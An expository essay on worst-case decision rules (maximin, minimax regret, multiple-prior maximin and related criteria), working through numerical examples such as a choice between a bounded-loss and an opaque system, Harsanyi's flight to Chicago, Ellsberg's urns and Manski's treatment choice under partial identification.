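# Minimax regret and worst-case decision rules when the worst failures are unknown

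## The decision rules and a worked choice between two systems

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the result depends on facts the chooser does not know. Its best-known rule is to maximise expected value, which means choosing the option with the highest probability-weighted average result. But sometimes nobody has probabilities that others would accept. An engineer cannot look up how often a new kind of control software fails in a way its designers never imagined. In the 1940s and 1950s, statisticians and economists developed rules that do not need probabilities. The two most prominent are worst-case rules: maximin, which ranks options by their worst outcomes, and minimax regret, which ranks them by how far they can fall short of the best option available.

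These rules matter most when an operator must choose between a bounded-loss system and an opaque one. For the bounded-loss system, there is credible evidence of a limit on the harm it can do. The opaque system usually performs better, but present evidence doesn't establish any limit on its worst loss. The worry is that it could have a tail failure, a rare outcome far worse than its ordinary performance would suggest. The operator needs to know when to prefer the bounded-loss system and when the rules can no longer guide the choice. A small numerical example answers much of this.

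### Options, states and payoffs

The decision maker has a set of options. The unknown facts might be one way or another, and each complete way they might be is a state. Every option c has a definite payoff w(c, s) in every state s. In the example an operator chooses between two systems, and the only unknown is whether the opaque one conceals a serious fault:

| Payoff | No hidden failure | Hidden failure |
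|---|---|---|
| Bounded-loss system | 60 | 10 |
| Opaque system | 100 | −L |

L is the size of the loss when the opaque system fails, and it is zero or more. The loss could be measured in money or any other quantity that can be added together.

One option dominates another if its payoff is at least as high in every state and higher in at least one. If the opaque system's payoff in the failure state were 20, it would dominate, and the operator could choose it from the table alone. With a payoff of −L, neither system dominates, and the operator needs a rule. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, report near-consensus on discarding dominated options but no consensus on how to choose among the rest. They say there are "reasonable" ways to proceed but no uniquely best one.

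The difficulty is greatest under deep uncertainty, when the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities of the states, and may also lack a full list of states. One attempt to complete the list is to add a catch-all "residual state". Economists usually use "ambiguity" for the milder case, in which the parties have a full list of states but no probabilities for them.

### Three rules, three answers

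If the operator does have a probability p(s) for each state, expected value tells them to choose the option c that maximises

Σ p(s) · w(c, s), summed over the states.

If a hidden failure has probability p, the bounded system is worth 60 − 50p on average and the opaque system 100 − (100 + L)p. The bounded system therefore has the higher expected value when p exceeds 40/(50 + L). This break-even probability is one sixth for a loss of 190 and 4 per cent for a loss of 950. Expected value can also favour caution, then, if the loss is large enough or the failure likely enough.

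Maximin drops the probabilities. The operator finds each option's worst payoff and takes the option whose worst is best:

maximise over c: the minimum over s of w(c, s).

Maximin, called minimax when stated in losses, favours the bounded system for every L of zero or more, because that system's worst payoff is 10 and the opaque system's is −L. Even at L = 0, where the opaque system's worst payoff is zero, an operator following the rule gives up 40 in one state to secure 10 in the other, however unlikely the failure is.

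Minimax regret starts from a different table. Regret, in a given state, is the payoff of the best option minus the payoff of the option chosen:

| Regret | No hidden failure | Hidden failure | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded-loss system | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Opaque system | 0 | 10 + L | 10 + L |

The operator then picks the option whose largest regret is smallest:

minimise over c: the maximum over s of [ best payoff available in s − w(c, s) ].

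Minimax regret picks the bounded system when 10 + L exceeds 40, or L exceeds 30. Below 30, the forgone benefit is the larger regret, so the rule picks the opaque system. Manski (2026) warns in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* that people sometimes confuse minimax regret with maximin, though the two agree only in special cases. Maximin looks at outcomes on their own, while minimax regret measures how much the operator loses through ignorance. Because that loss depends on the other options available, adding an option nobody chooses can change the ranking, a property called menu dependence.

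With two options and two states, minimax regret recommends the same choice as maximising expected value with a probability of ½ on the hidden failure. Setting p = ½ in the break-even formula gives L = 30. So although minimax regret needs no probabilities, its recommendation can match one based on a specific and perhaps implausible probability.

### Wald, Savage and the ladder

The statistician Abraham Wald made the minimax rule part of a general theory of statistics. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) defended a minimax solution only as reasonable, in general, when no probability distribution over the states exists or the experimenter does not know it. Leonard Savage reviewed the book in 1951 and, as Dominitz and Manski recount, complained that looking only at worst-case states was too pessimistic. He proposed minimax regret instead. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first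 published in 1954, Savage (1972) preferred the term "loss" to "regret", which seemed to him "charged with emotion" and wrongly suggested that the chooser eventually learns the size of the mistake. He also played down his own originality, since Wald had regarded as typical those problems in which the best attainable payoff is zero in every state, and the two rules coincide in such problems.

Savage argued against Wald's version with the example of a ladder whose owner suspects a dangerous defect. Throwing it away and buying another has a payoff of −1 whether or not it is defective. Using it has a payoff of −10, from an injury, if it is defective and 1 if it is sound. Under maximin the owner throws it away, which may be sensible. But suppose the owner can first test the ladder for free. If the ladder is defective, no policy can do better than −1, and any policy that sometimes trusts a favourable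 test does slightly worse on average, because the test might be wrong. So under maximin the owner still throws the ladder away "no matter what tests tend to show that it is sound", which Savage thought absurd.

The same argument applies to the two systems. Suppose an inspection of the opaque system gives the wrong verdict one time in twenty, whichever state is true, and L is 190. An operator who installs whichever system the inspection favours has an expected regret of 2 if there is no hidden failure (a twentieth of 40) and 10 if there is (a twentieth of 200). The largest regret falls from 40 to 10, so the inspection is well worth having under minimax regret. It is worth nothing under maximin, because the operator installs the bounded system whatever the verdict.

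Giovanni Parmigiani argued in 1992 that minimax regret does not entirely escape the complaint, because he found relevant experiments that a follower of the rule would never pay for. Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, replied that the flaw is milder than it looks. In some problems no experiment has any value under maximin, whereas one can always devise a hypothetical experiment that a follower of minimax regret would pay for. Sadler adds that people who maximise expected value also decline to pay for some relevant experiments. That seems a fair reply, and Savage's original point still holds against maximin.

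### Dividing the work

So far the operator has had to pick one system outright. Suppose instead that the operator can give a share q of the work to the opaque system and the rest to the bounded one, and that payoffs scale with the shares. Take L = 190. Without a hidden failure the combination pays 60 + 40q, which is 40(1 − q) short of the best available. With one it pays 10 − 200q, which is 200q short. Raising q shrinks one shortfall and enlarges the other, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

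40(1 − q) = 200q, which gives q = 1/6.

One sixth of the work goes to the opaque system and the rest goes to the bounded system, so the largest regret is 200/6, or about 33.3. The largest regret would be 40 if the bounded system did all the work and 200 if the opaque system did.

*Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (Manski 2022) gives the general formula for two options whose payoffs lie within known limits. Let A be the most by which the bounded system can beat the opaque one, and B the most by which the opaque one can beat the bounded one. Under minimax regret, the opaque system's share of the work is B/(A + B), and the largest regret is AB/(A + B). Setting A = 200 and B = 40 gives the figures above. When neither option dominates, the share is strictly between zero and one, so an operator who follows minimax regret and can split the work always does. Under maximin, the operator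 here gives all the work to the bounded system, because both systems do worst in the same state and moving any work to the opaque system lowers the payoff in that state. Under expected value, splitting the work never beats using the better system alone, because the expected payoff of a split is an average of the two systems' expected payoffs.

One sixth was also the break-even probability of failure at L = 190. Wald showed that, under fairly weak conditions, a minimax solution is also the best choice against a "least favorable" distribution, the one under which even a chooser who knows the probabilities does worst. In the regret table, someone who knows p expects a regret of 200p from the opaque system and 40(1 − p) from the bounded one, and chooses the system with the smaller regret. That smaller regret is highest where the two are equal, at p = 1/6, where it is again 33.3. The equations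 for p and q are the same because each system has zero regret in one of the two states. With more options or more states, the share and the probability will usually differ. Both come entirely from the payoffs, so neither is an estimate of how likely a failure is.

Mixing can mean dividing the cases between the two systems, as above, or choosing one system for all of them at random. The difference is large for tail failures. Manski applies the first kind to a planner who gives some patients one treatment and the rest another, so that neither possible error affects everybody. In the second kind, the operator rolls a die and installs the opaque system everywhere if a six comes up. The mathematics is the same, but 33.3 is only the average regret before the roll. Afterwards, the operator faces a regret of 0, 40 or 200. The average may do little to reassure someone who has only one decision to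 make and fears a catastrophe.

Even physically dividing the work between the systems helps only if the harm shrinks with the opaque system's share. Suppose that one faulty unit is enough to cause the whole loss of 190, as when a single breach exposes an entire network. With a sixth of the work on the opaque system, the payoff in the failure state is five sixths of 10 minus the full 190, or about −181.7. The regret there is 191.7, almost as bad as using the opaque system for everything. Any positive share leads to a regret of at least 190, so the minimax regret choice is again the bounded system alone. A proposal to use a risky system for a small share of the work therefore needs evidence that limiting its share would also limit the harm from its failures.

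Savage also supplied the best-known counterexample to the mixing rule. Suppose someone in the early 1950s is offered an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars will be obsolete by 1970. The two possible mistakes are equally costly, so a follower of minimax regret tosses a fair coin to decide whether to take the bet. Yet almost anyone at the time would have called betting against obsolescence a sound investment. The rule ignores whatever the chooser knows about likelihoods. Savage still thought it acceptable in some cases, roughly when the smallest achievable maximum regret is small compared with what the alternatives could lose in states that common sense does not rule out. If a critic has a tip favoring another option, the chooser can reply that their own loss is limited to a tolerable amount, which the critic cannot promise. By that standard the one-sixth mixture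 is a middling case, because 33.3 is much less than 200 but hardly less than 40.

### Rules that use some probabilities

Between a full set of probabilities and none at all lie several compromises.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed one in a series of short notes for the Cowles Commission in 1951, for situations in which, as *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains, the evidence is too sparse to support probabilities. Hurwicz weighting ranks each option by

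a · (best payoff) + (1 − a) · (worst payoff),

where a, between 0 and 1, expresses how optimistic the chooser is. At a = 0 this is maximin. With L = 190 the bounded system scores 10 + 50a and the opaque system −190 + 290a, so the opaque system wins only if a exceeds five sixths. The weakness is that a describes the chooser's temperament and not the world, and two operators with the same evidence can defend opposite choices.

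Multiple-prior maximin suits a chooser who can narrow the probabilities down to a set Π without settling on one. The operator works out each option's expected payoff under every distribution in the set and ranks the option by the lowest:

maximise over c: the minimum over π in Π of the expected payoff of c under π.

Suppose experts put the chance of a hidden failure between 1 and 10 per cent. The lowest expected payoffs are then 55 for the bounded system and 71 for the opaque one, so the rule chooses the opaque system. If the range extends to 20 per cent, the lowest expected payoffs fall to 50 for the bounded system and 42 for the opaque one, and the rule chooses the bounded system. Only the highest probability in the range affects the choice, which switches to the bounded system when that probability exceeds one sixth. The rule is the same as expected value when the set contains a single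 probability distribution, and the same as maximin when it contains every distribution.

One can also minimise the largest expected regret over the set. Savage had a related rule for groups whose members share the same aims but disagree about the facts. It compares expected payoffs instead of averaging regrets. Each member, using their own probabilities, takes the expected payoff of the option they think best and subtracts the expected payoff of the group's choice. The group then makes the largest of these shortfalls as small as possible. Suppose one director puts the chance of failure at 1 per cent and another at 50 per cent. Using the bounded system alone gives the first director a shortfall of 37.6, and using the opaque system alone gives the second a shortfall of 80. Giving about 32 per cent of the work to the opaque system holds each director's shortfall to 25.6. Savage saw the appeal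 of a compromise in which no member expects a large loss. He also called the rule "flagrantly undemocratic", because an opinion counts the same whether one member holds it or fifty do, and noted that members might lie about their probabilities to sway the result.

Conditional value-at-risk, a measure common in finance, needs a full probability distribution but looks only at the bad end of it. It is the average of the worst few per cent of outcomes. For a fraction α,

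CVaR(c) = (1/α) · ∫ Q(u) du, for u from 0 to α,

where Q(u) is the payoff at the point u of the way up from option c's worst outcome to its best. Let the chance of failure be 2 per cent and α be 5 per cent. The opaque system's worst 5 per cent consists of two parts failure at −190 and three parts normal running at 100, an average of −16. The bounded system's average is 40. Its plain expected value is far lower than the opaque system's, at 59 against 94.2, yet on this measure it wins easily. At α = 5 per cent it wins whenever the chance of failure exceeds 1 in 120, which is one sixth of one twentieth. The measure magnifies small probabilities, but somebody has to supply them, and for a failure nobody has seen, the far end of the distribution is just where the data run out.

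### When the loss has no limit, and when the disaster is shared

All of this arithmetic took L as given. Three changes to the example show how much depends on that.

Suppose L has no known limit, so that for every size of loss there is a state in which the opaque system causes it. Giving that system any positive share q of the work now carries a regret of q(10 + L), which has no upper limit. Giving it no work carries a regret of 40. Minimax regret and maximin therefore both assign the opaque system no work. Increasing its benefits doesn't change this result. If its normal payoff rises from 100 to a million, the bounded system's regret becomes 999,940, which is still finite. An inspection no longer helps either if it has any chance of passing a faulty system, because a small fraction of an unlimited loss is unlimited. Expected value may still allow a comparison, provided that the probabilities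 fall fast enough as the losses grow; otherwise the expected loss is infinite.

The advice is firm, but it depends entirely on the loss L having no ceiling. With a ceiling of 9,950, the opaque system would get 0.4 per cent of the work; with 950, it would get 4 per cent. The choice therefore depends on which states belong on the list. Dominitz and Manski describe two ways of getting the list wrong: "incredible certitude", which rules out possibilities without good grounds, and a kind of nihilism, which keeps possibilities in defiance of credible information. An operator who refuses every ceiling on L needs to show that the refusal doesn't defy credible information, and a vendor who proposes a ceiling needs to show good grounds for it. The advice also requires a limit on the opaque system's benefits. If both the loss and the benefits are unlimited, every split between the systems has unlimited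 regret, so minimax regret ranks all the options equally and gives no advice.

If we set L back to 190 and add a third state, a disaster with a payoff of −500 whichever system is running, each system's worst payoff is −500. Maximin then ranks them equally, and removing dominated options does not break the tie, because neither system dominates the other. Minimax regret still selects the one-sixth mixture, because both systems have zero regret in the new state. Savage built the same feature into a guessing game with coins, in which the player pays a tax of 10 or collects a bonus of 20 depending on facts that no guess affects, so the tax and the bonus drop out of the regret.

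Maximin can fail even without an exact tie. Suppose the disaster causes a loss of 499 with the opaque system and 500 with the bounded one. Under maximin the operator must choose the opaque system because its loss in the disaster is one unit smaller, and the hidden failure, with its loss of 190, has no bearing on the choice. Once some disaster is bad enough to be the worst case for both systems, even a tiny difference between their losses in it decides the choice under maximin. Under minimax regret, the one-unit difference adds a regret of 1 and doesn't change the choice.

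Finally, suppose the bounded system's limit is mistaken and neither system has one. If both payoffs are minus infinity in the same state, regret there is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined, so the rule can't be applied. If the loss in each state is finite but losses across states have no upper limit, the result depends on whether the two systems fail together. If they fail in different states, both have unlimited regret and the rule again can't choose between them. If they always fail together and the opaque system is worse by 5 each time, the regret from choosing it in those states is only 5, however large the losses. Minimax regret can therefore handle unlimited losses as long as the difference between the two systems' losses is limited, and evidence about that difference may be easier to get than evidence of a limit on either loss.

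## Harsanyi's flight to Chicago: is it rational to plan for the worst?

Savage thought maximin too pessimistic. The economist Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, went further and called its advice irrational. He imagines someone in New York with two job offers. One job is in the city, tedious and badly paid. The other is interesting and well paid, but it is in Chicago and starts the next day, so taking it means flying, and the plane might crash. Harsanyi describes the outcomes only in words. To put numbers on them, let the New York job be worth 0, the Chicago job 1 and death −100,000:

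| Payoff | Plane crashes | Plane lands safely |
|---|---|---|
| New York job | 0 | 0 |
| Chicago job | −100,000 | 1 |

Under maximin the traveller stays in New York, however small the chance of a crash and however much they want the Chicago job. Harsanyi objects that maximin violates a continuity requirement. The traveller would go if a crash were impossible, but under maximin a one-in-a-trillion chance of a crash reverses the decision. The expected value of going, by contrast, falls gradually as the probability of a crash, p, rises. It equals 1 − 100,001p, so the traveller should go when p is below about 1 in 100,000. When p is one in a million, the expected value is about 0.9.

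Minimax regret does no better here, since it also requires staying in New York. The largest possible regret is 1 for staying, from forgoing the job, and 100,000 for flying.

Harsanyi assumes that nothing but a plane crash could kill the traveller in the near future. Suppose instead that a taxi might also kill the traveller if they stay in New York. Both options now have a worst payoff of −100,000, so maximin no longer favours either. Minimax regret now favours flying instead of staying. The largest regret from staying is now 100,001, because the traveller could have been alive in Chicago with the better job, while the largest regret from flying is still 100,000. Adding a state to the list changes the recommendation even though nobody has learned anything about the safety of planes or taxis, because without probabilities a remote state counts as much as a common one. The taxi example also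 weakens Harsanyi's joke that a follower of maximin could never cross a street. People can die at home too, so maximin would more often fail to choose between going out and staying in than recommend staying in.

The example shows that a rule is unreasonable if it disregards a probability known to be tiny. Airliners have long safety records, and the traveller would be foolish to ignore them. But Harsanyi's advice to take the Chicago job depends on the traveller assigning a low enough probability to a crash. If the aircraft is a prototype that nobody has flown, the example doesn't settle whether the traveller is entitled to assign a probability that low.

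### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

Harsanyi was reviewing *A Theory of Justice*, in which the philosopher John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in it. Harsanyi had used a similar device in the 1950s. He supposed that each person had an equal chance of being anyone, and concluded that they would choose the society with the highest average welfare. Rawls objected to assigning probabilities without evidence. He argued that people behind the veil would instead judge a society largely by how its worst-off members fare, much as maximin judges an option by its worst payoff.

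Rawls did not recommend maximin in general. He supplied a counterexample in which one option pays either 0 or n and the other pays either 1/n or 1. Under maximin, the second option is always better because its worst payoff, 1/n, is more than 0. When n is a million, the chooser gives up a chance at a million to guarantee at least a millionth. Rawls agreed that this is irrational for large n, though he denied that such choices arise in designing a society's basic institutions.

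Rawls thought maximin plausible when three conditions hold together: knowledge of the probabilities is impossible or very insecure, the chooser cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the other options have outcomes the chooser could hardly accept. He adapted these conditions from the economist William Fellner.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner based a precautionary principle on these conditions. Such a principle calls for action against a serious threat before the science is certain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, Gardiner's version applies maximin when Rawls's conditions hold and the threat is also "realistic". Without this addition, anyone could demand precautions by inventing a catastrophe. Gardiner's everyday example is insurance, where people pay a small sum to avoid a loss they could not bear.

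Harsanyi's flight meets only two of the four conditions. Changing the aircraft, and then the job, brings in the others:

| Condition | Airliner, much better job | Prototype, much better job | Prototype, slightly better job |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reliable probabilities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Little to gain above the guaranteed minimum | No | No | Yes |
| An unacceptable outcome if the traveller flies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
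| A realistic threat | Yes | Yes | Yes |

So Gardiner's principle does not require Harsanyi's traveller to stay at home, and the example refutes only unrestricted maximin, which Rawls also rejected. If the plane were a prototype and the new job only slightly better, hardly anyone would fly. The choice is hard when the plane is a prototype and the job is much better. This case has the same structure as the choice between a bounded-loss system and an opaque one, since the benefit is large and nobody can put a probability on the disaster. Gardiner's conditions are not all met in this case, so the principle does not apply.

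Jonathan Aldred, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, interprets caring little for gains to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. If death is such an outcome, the principle extends to the hard case. But people who fly to take a better job accept a small chance of death in exchange for a gain. Aldred's interpretation is more convincing for disasters that people wouldn't risk however small the chance.

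Harsanyi's reply to any restricted version of maximin was that the rule sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but only when the option it picks has the highest expected value or almost the highest. When the two rules' choices differ widely in expected value, he thought maximizing expected value was always the sensible choice. The case of the prototype and the slightly better job fits this account. If the better job is worth only 0.01, flying has the higher expected value only when the chance of a crash is below about one in ten million, and nobody would believe that of an untried aircraft. Expected value therefore explains the easy case without maximin, but in the hard case it requires a probability that the evidence doesn't supply.

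Harsanyi and Rawls also disagreed about whether scale matters. Harsanyi had imagined a doctor with one dose of an antibiotic and two patients with pneumonia, one otherwise healthy and the other dying of cancer. If the worst-off person has absolute priority, the doctor must give the dose to the cancer patient, who would gain only a few months, even though it would let the other patient live a normal life. Rawls (1974) answered in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* that his criterion was meant for a society's institutions, not for small-scale cases. He also insisted that the criterion for a fair distribution and the rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things". Harsanyi replied that a health service could face the doctor's choice with several hundred thousand patients. He seems right that size alone makes no difference. But the doctor knows what the drug will do for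 each patient, so the case tests a principle of distribution, not a rule for choosing when probabilities are unknown.

Other critics have attacked precautionary principles themselves. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim to have captured our intuitions about the central cases, and argues that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation capture them better. Stewart (2024) makes a more formal challenge in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*. A precautionary principle might rule out whichever of two options is more likely to be fatal and permit both when they are equally likely to be. If two flights are equally likely to crash but one is more likely to lead to a good job, this principle permits either, while common sense permits only the one with the better prospects. Stewart proves that such conflicts persist even when people can compare only some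 of the likelihoods and values. He concedes that a defender might drop the clause permitting both options in a tie, but he also has a result for a version without it. Gardiner can partly avoid the difficulty, because his principle applies only where likelihoods are unavailable or very insecure.

### Sunstein on what caution costs

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has defended maximin in some cases of Knightian uncertainty, where people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. He thinks regulators rarely face this uncertainty in its pure form, because they can usually give at least a range of probabilities. When they do face it, he leaves open whether rationality requires maximin or forbids it. He advises regulators to ask how much worse the worst case is under one option than under the other, and how much they would lose by avoiding it.

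In one of Sunstein's examples, a new technology would bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best, compared with a ban, and a net loss of $10 million at worst. A regulator following maximin would ban it. Sunstein would consider allowing it, because a loss of $10 million may not matter much. Minimax regret also favors allowing it, since the largest regret from a ban is $2 billion and the largest regret from allowing the technology is $10 million. Sunstein's two questions amount to a rough regret calculation. In another example the worst payoffs are −5 and −6, and he says that the choice depends on whether the difference is trivial or a matter of life and death. The payoffs in such a calculation must therefore measure how much each outcome matters, which a sum of money may not do.

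Sunstein's main warning is that maximin can exhaust a society's budget. Suppose a society faces 20 hazards that might be catastrophic, with unknown probabilities, and 20 others that are merely very bad, some with a 90 per cent chance of happening. It can eliminate any of them at a high price. If it follows maximin, it spends whatever is necessary on the potential catastrophes and may have nothing left for harms that are almost certain. The spending on precautions alone could make it poor. Someone who applies maximin to one hazard at a time will overlook the total cost, because each precaution looks affordable by itself.

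He also warns that a precaution can remove great benefits along with the danger, as when a ban on a genetically modified crop deprives hungry people of cheap food. Still, he concludes that strong protection is reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting for more information would be imprudent. Applying this guidance takes judgement, so two careful regulators could apply it to the prototype and disagree.

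### Bets that reveal probabilities, and urns that don't

Harsanyi would say that the traveller always has a probability. Suppose you are offered a choice between two free bets, one paying $100 if a certain candidate wins the next election and the other paying $100 if the candidate does not win. It would be silly to refuse both. If you take the first, Harsanyi infers that you give the candidate at least an even chance, and if you take the second, at most an even chance. He concludes that followers of maximin also act on probabilities. They behave as if the worst outcome were certain or nearly certain, and are responsible for the consequences.

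This overstates the case for a single decision. A traveller who turns down the Chicago job behaves like someone who puts the chance of a crash at 1 in 100,001 or more, which is not an unreasonable estimate for a prototype. Only someone who would refuse the flight however good the job was behaves as if a crash were nearly certain.

Sunstein answers that a choice can reveal a probability without there being a good reason for that probability. An observer could work out probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but nobody would use those numbers to regulate an industry. This seems right, but the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg gave a more damaging reply by describing sensible people whose choices don't match any set of probabilities.

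Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, called such behaviour "deliberate and orderly". In one version of his experiment, urn A holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Urn B holds 100 balls, all red or black, but nobody says how many of each. A bet pays $100 if the ball drawn has the colour you named. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on, but prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B. If they prefer black from A to black from B, they must think black from B has a probability below one half. By the same reasoning, they must think red from B also has a probability below one half, but the two probabilities must add up to one.

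The urns show a gap in Harsanyi's argument. If someone is offered only the two bets on urn B, they will take one, and Harsanyi would infer that they give that colour a probability of at least one half. If the bets on urn A are added, the same person's choices imply a probability of less than one half for both colours, which is inconsistent. Harsanyi's election bet yields a consistent answer because it offers too few options to reveal this kind of inconsistency.

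### The Gilboa-Schmeidler axioms

Harsanyi could still call Ellsberg's subjects irrational, since they violate axioms that he found compelling. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (working paper 1986, journal version 1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that a slightly weaker set of axioms permits the subjects' choices. The rule they derived, multiple-prior maximin, ranks each option by its lowest expected payoff over a set of priors (probability distributions that someone holds before seeing further evidence).

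They kept most of the usual axioms. The chooser can rank any two options, and the ranking is transitive, so anyone who prefers f to g and g to h also prefers f to h. An option that is at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall. The ranking is continuous, meaning that if f is better than g and g better than h, then mixing a small enough chance of h into f leaves it better than g, and mixing a small enough chance of f into h leaves it worse than g. Finally, the chooser prefers at least one option to another.

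The change is to the independence axiom. In its standard form, mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change their ranking. Suppose someone is indifferent between betting on black and betting on red from urn B, and each bet is mixed half and half with the bet on red. The first mixture is a coin toss between black and red, which wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains. The second is just the bet on red. Standard independence requires indifference between them, but someone who dislikes unknown odds will prefer the coin toss, because the two colours hedge each other. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore use a weaker axiom, certainty-independence, which applies only when the third option has the same payoff in every state and so can't act as a hedge. Another of their axioms, uncertainty aversion, requires a mixture of two equally good options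 to be at least as good as either.

Their theorem is that a chooser satisfies these axioms if and only if there are a utility function u and a set C of probability distributions such that the chooser ranks f at least as high as g exactly when

min over P in C of E_P[u(f)] ≥ min over P in C of E_P[u(g)],

where E_P is the expected value under P. The set is unique, and the utility function is unique apart from its zero point and its unit. The main step in the proof is to find, for each option, a distribution under which its expected utility equals the value the chooser gives it, while no other option's expected utility falls below its own value. Uncertainty aversion guarantees that such distributions exist, and C is built from them.

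For urn B, suppose C contains every chance of black from 40 to 60 per cent. If utility is counted in dollars, a bet on either colour from urn B is worth $40 and a bet on urn A is worth $50, so the chooser prefers urn A, as in Ellsberg's pattern. In the original flight example, when the chance of a crash is known, every distribution in the set gives it the same probability. A follower of multiple-prior maximin then maximises expected value and, if that chance is one in a million, flies to Chicago.

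It also allows a position between Harsanyi and Rawls. Stefánsson (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, notes that neither explored what people behind the veil would choose if they disliked unknown odds, and argues that this attitude supports a form of egalitarianism. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) favors risk-avoidance as the basis over dislike of unknown odds. People can be risk-avoidant even when they know the probabilities, so on that view the case for worst-case reasoning does not depend on the odds being unknown.

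### Changing plans and refusing free information

The strongest objections concern what happens when new information arrives. They are easiest to see in another of Ellsberg's urns, described on the economics teaching site EconPort. The urn has 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion, and the prize is again $100. Suppose a chooser's set of priors allows for any number of black balls from 0 to 60. A bet on "black or yellow" wins with probability two thirds whatever the mix, so it is worth $66.67. A bet on "red or yellow" could have a probability of winning as low as one third, so its worst-case value is $33.33, and the chooser plans to bet on "black or yellow".

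Someone then draws a ball and announces that it is not yellow, which leaves a choice between black and red. After the chooser updates every prior in the set, the probability of red lies between one third and one, and the probability of black between zero and two thirds. In the worst case, red is now worth $33.33 and black nothing, so the chooser wants to switch to red. Abandoning a plan on hearing news that the chooser had already allowed for when making it is called dynamic inconsistency.

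Now suppose the chooser can find out for free whether the ball is yellow before placing the bet. They foresee the switch, so they know that listening leads to "red or yellow", worth $33.33, while not listening leaves them with a bet worth $66.67. They would pay up to $33.33 not to be told. They could avoid this by sticking to black after the announcement, but then they would be betting on black only because of a prize on yellow that they can no longer win. Without that prize, they would have preferred red from the start. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that treating Ellsberg's choices as rational leads to behaviour most economists would call absurd, including aversion to information and sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs.

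A wider set of priors can remove the inconsistency, but the chooser would have to combine every possible chance of yellow with every possible chance of red among the remaining colours. One of the resulting distributions makes red certain, although the chooser knows that only 30 of the 90 balls are red.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that the refusal of free information comes from trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. The urn example supports this, because "black or yellow" was a safe bet only while any shortage of black balls meant more yellow ones. The announcement removes that hedge, and the chooser expects to react to the loss in a way they now disapprove of. If they could commit to black beforehand, the news would do them no harm. A regulator can often commit in this way by publishing before a test what it will do on each result. The objection is more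 serious for someone who can't commit in advance.

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, concedes more to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, agreeing that the existing theories fail to show that Ellsberg's choices are rational. But he argues that a rational chooser under ambiguity seeks robust choices, which depend on context and may legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions. If he is right, menu dependence, often considered a defect of minimax regret, is not by itself a reason to reject a rule.

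None of these replies explains where the set of priors should come from. The theorem guarantees that someone who obeys the axioms behaves as if they had such a set, but a wide set might reflect thin evidence or just timidity. Al-Najjar and Weinstein doubt that these sets represent beliefs in the ordinary sense. Gilboa and Schmeidler allow a second interpretation, in which C contains the distributions that are possible in a statistical problem. This works well for the urn, where the known numbers of balls fix the set, but nothing similar fixes it for the prototype. The traveller flies if the highest crash probability in the set is one in a million and stays if it is one in 10,000. A few thousand safe test flights would not rule out the higher figure.

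## Choosing a treatment when some outcomes are not on the list

Enough further flights would show whether the prototype crashes once in 10,000 trips, but some other gaps in knowledge remain however much data we collect. A doctor who gives a patient one treatment never sees how that patient would have done under another, and treating a million more patients the same way doesn't help. Economists call this an identification problem, as opposed to statistical imprecision, which shrinks as the sample grows. A quantity is partially identified when the data and credible assumptions narrow it to a range but not to a single value.

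Suppose national records cover every patient with some disease. Sixty per cent received treatment A, and half of them survived. The other 40 per cent received treatment B, and 70 per cent of them survived, perhaps because doctors gave B to the healthier patients. Manski works out what the records alone establish by letting the missing outcomes take every possible value. If everyone had received A, the survivors would include the 30 per cent of all patients who took A and lived, plus anything from none to all of the 40 per cent who took B. Survival under A would be between 30 and 70 per cent, and by the same reasoning survival under B would be between 28 and 88 per cent. Records like these can't show which treatment is better unless everyone on one lived and everyone on the other died.

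Assumptions can narrow the range. Suppose three doctors' records put survival under a treatment at 40 to 70 per cent, 20 to 60 per cent and 50 to 100 per cent. If the three groups of patients would respond alike, the true rate lies in all three ranges, so it is between 50 and 60 per cent. But they may not respond alike. Stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions that deserve less trust, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility".

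A randomised trial removes the worry that healthier patients were more likely to get one of the treatments, because chance decides who gets what. But it may not test the policy a planner is considering. In the Perry Preschool Project, an American experiment, 67 per cent of the children assigned to preschool later finished high school, against 49 per cent of the others. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, asks what would happen if a government offered the programme without requiring it. The graduation rate could be anywhere from 16 to 100 per cent. At worst, every child whose graduation depends on preschool gets the wrong option, and only those who would graduate either way do so. The rate reaches 100 per cent if every child gets an option that leads to graduation.

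### X-Pox and divided treatment

In the example with the national records, a planner who follows maximin gives everyone A, because its worst case is 30 per cent survival and B's is 28. B could beat A by as much as 58 percentage points, while A could beat B by at most 42. A planner who follows minimax regret therefore gives B to 58 per cent of patients and A to the rest, by the formula for mixtures given earlier.

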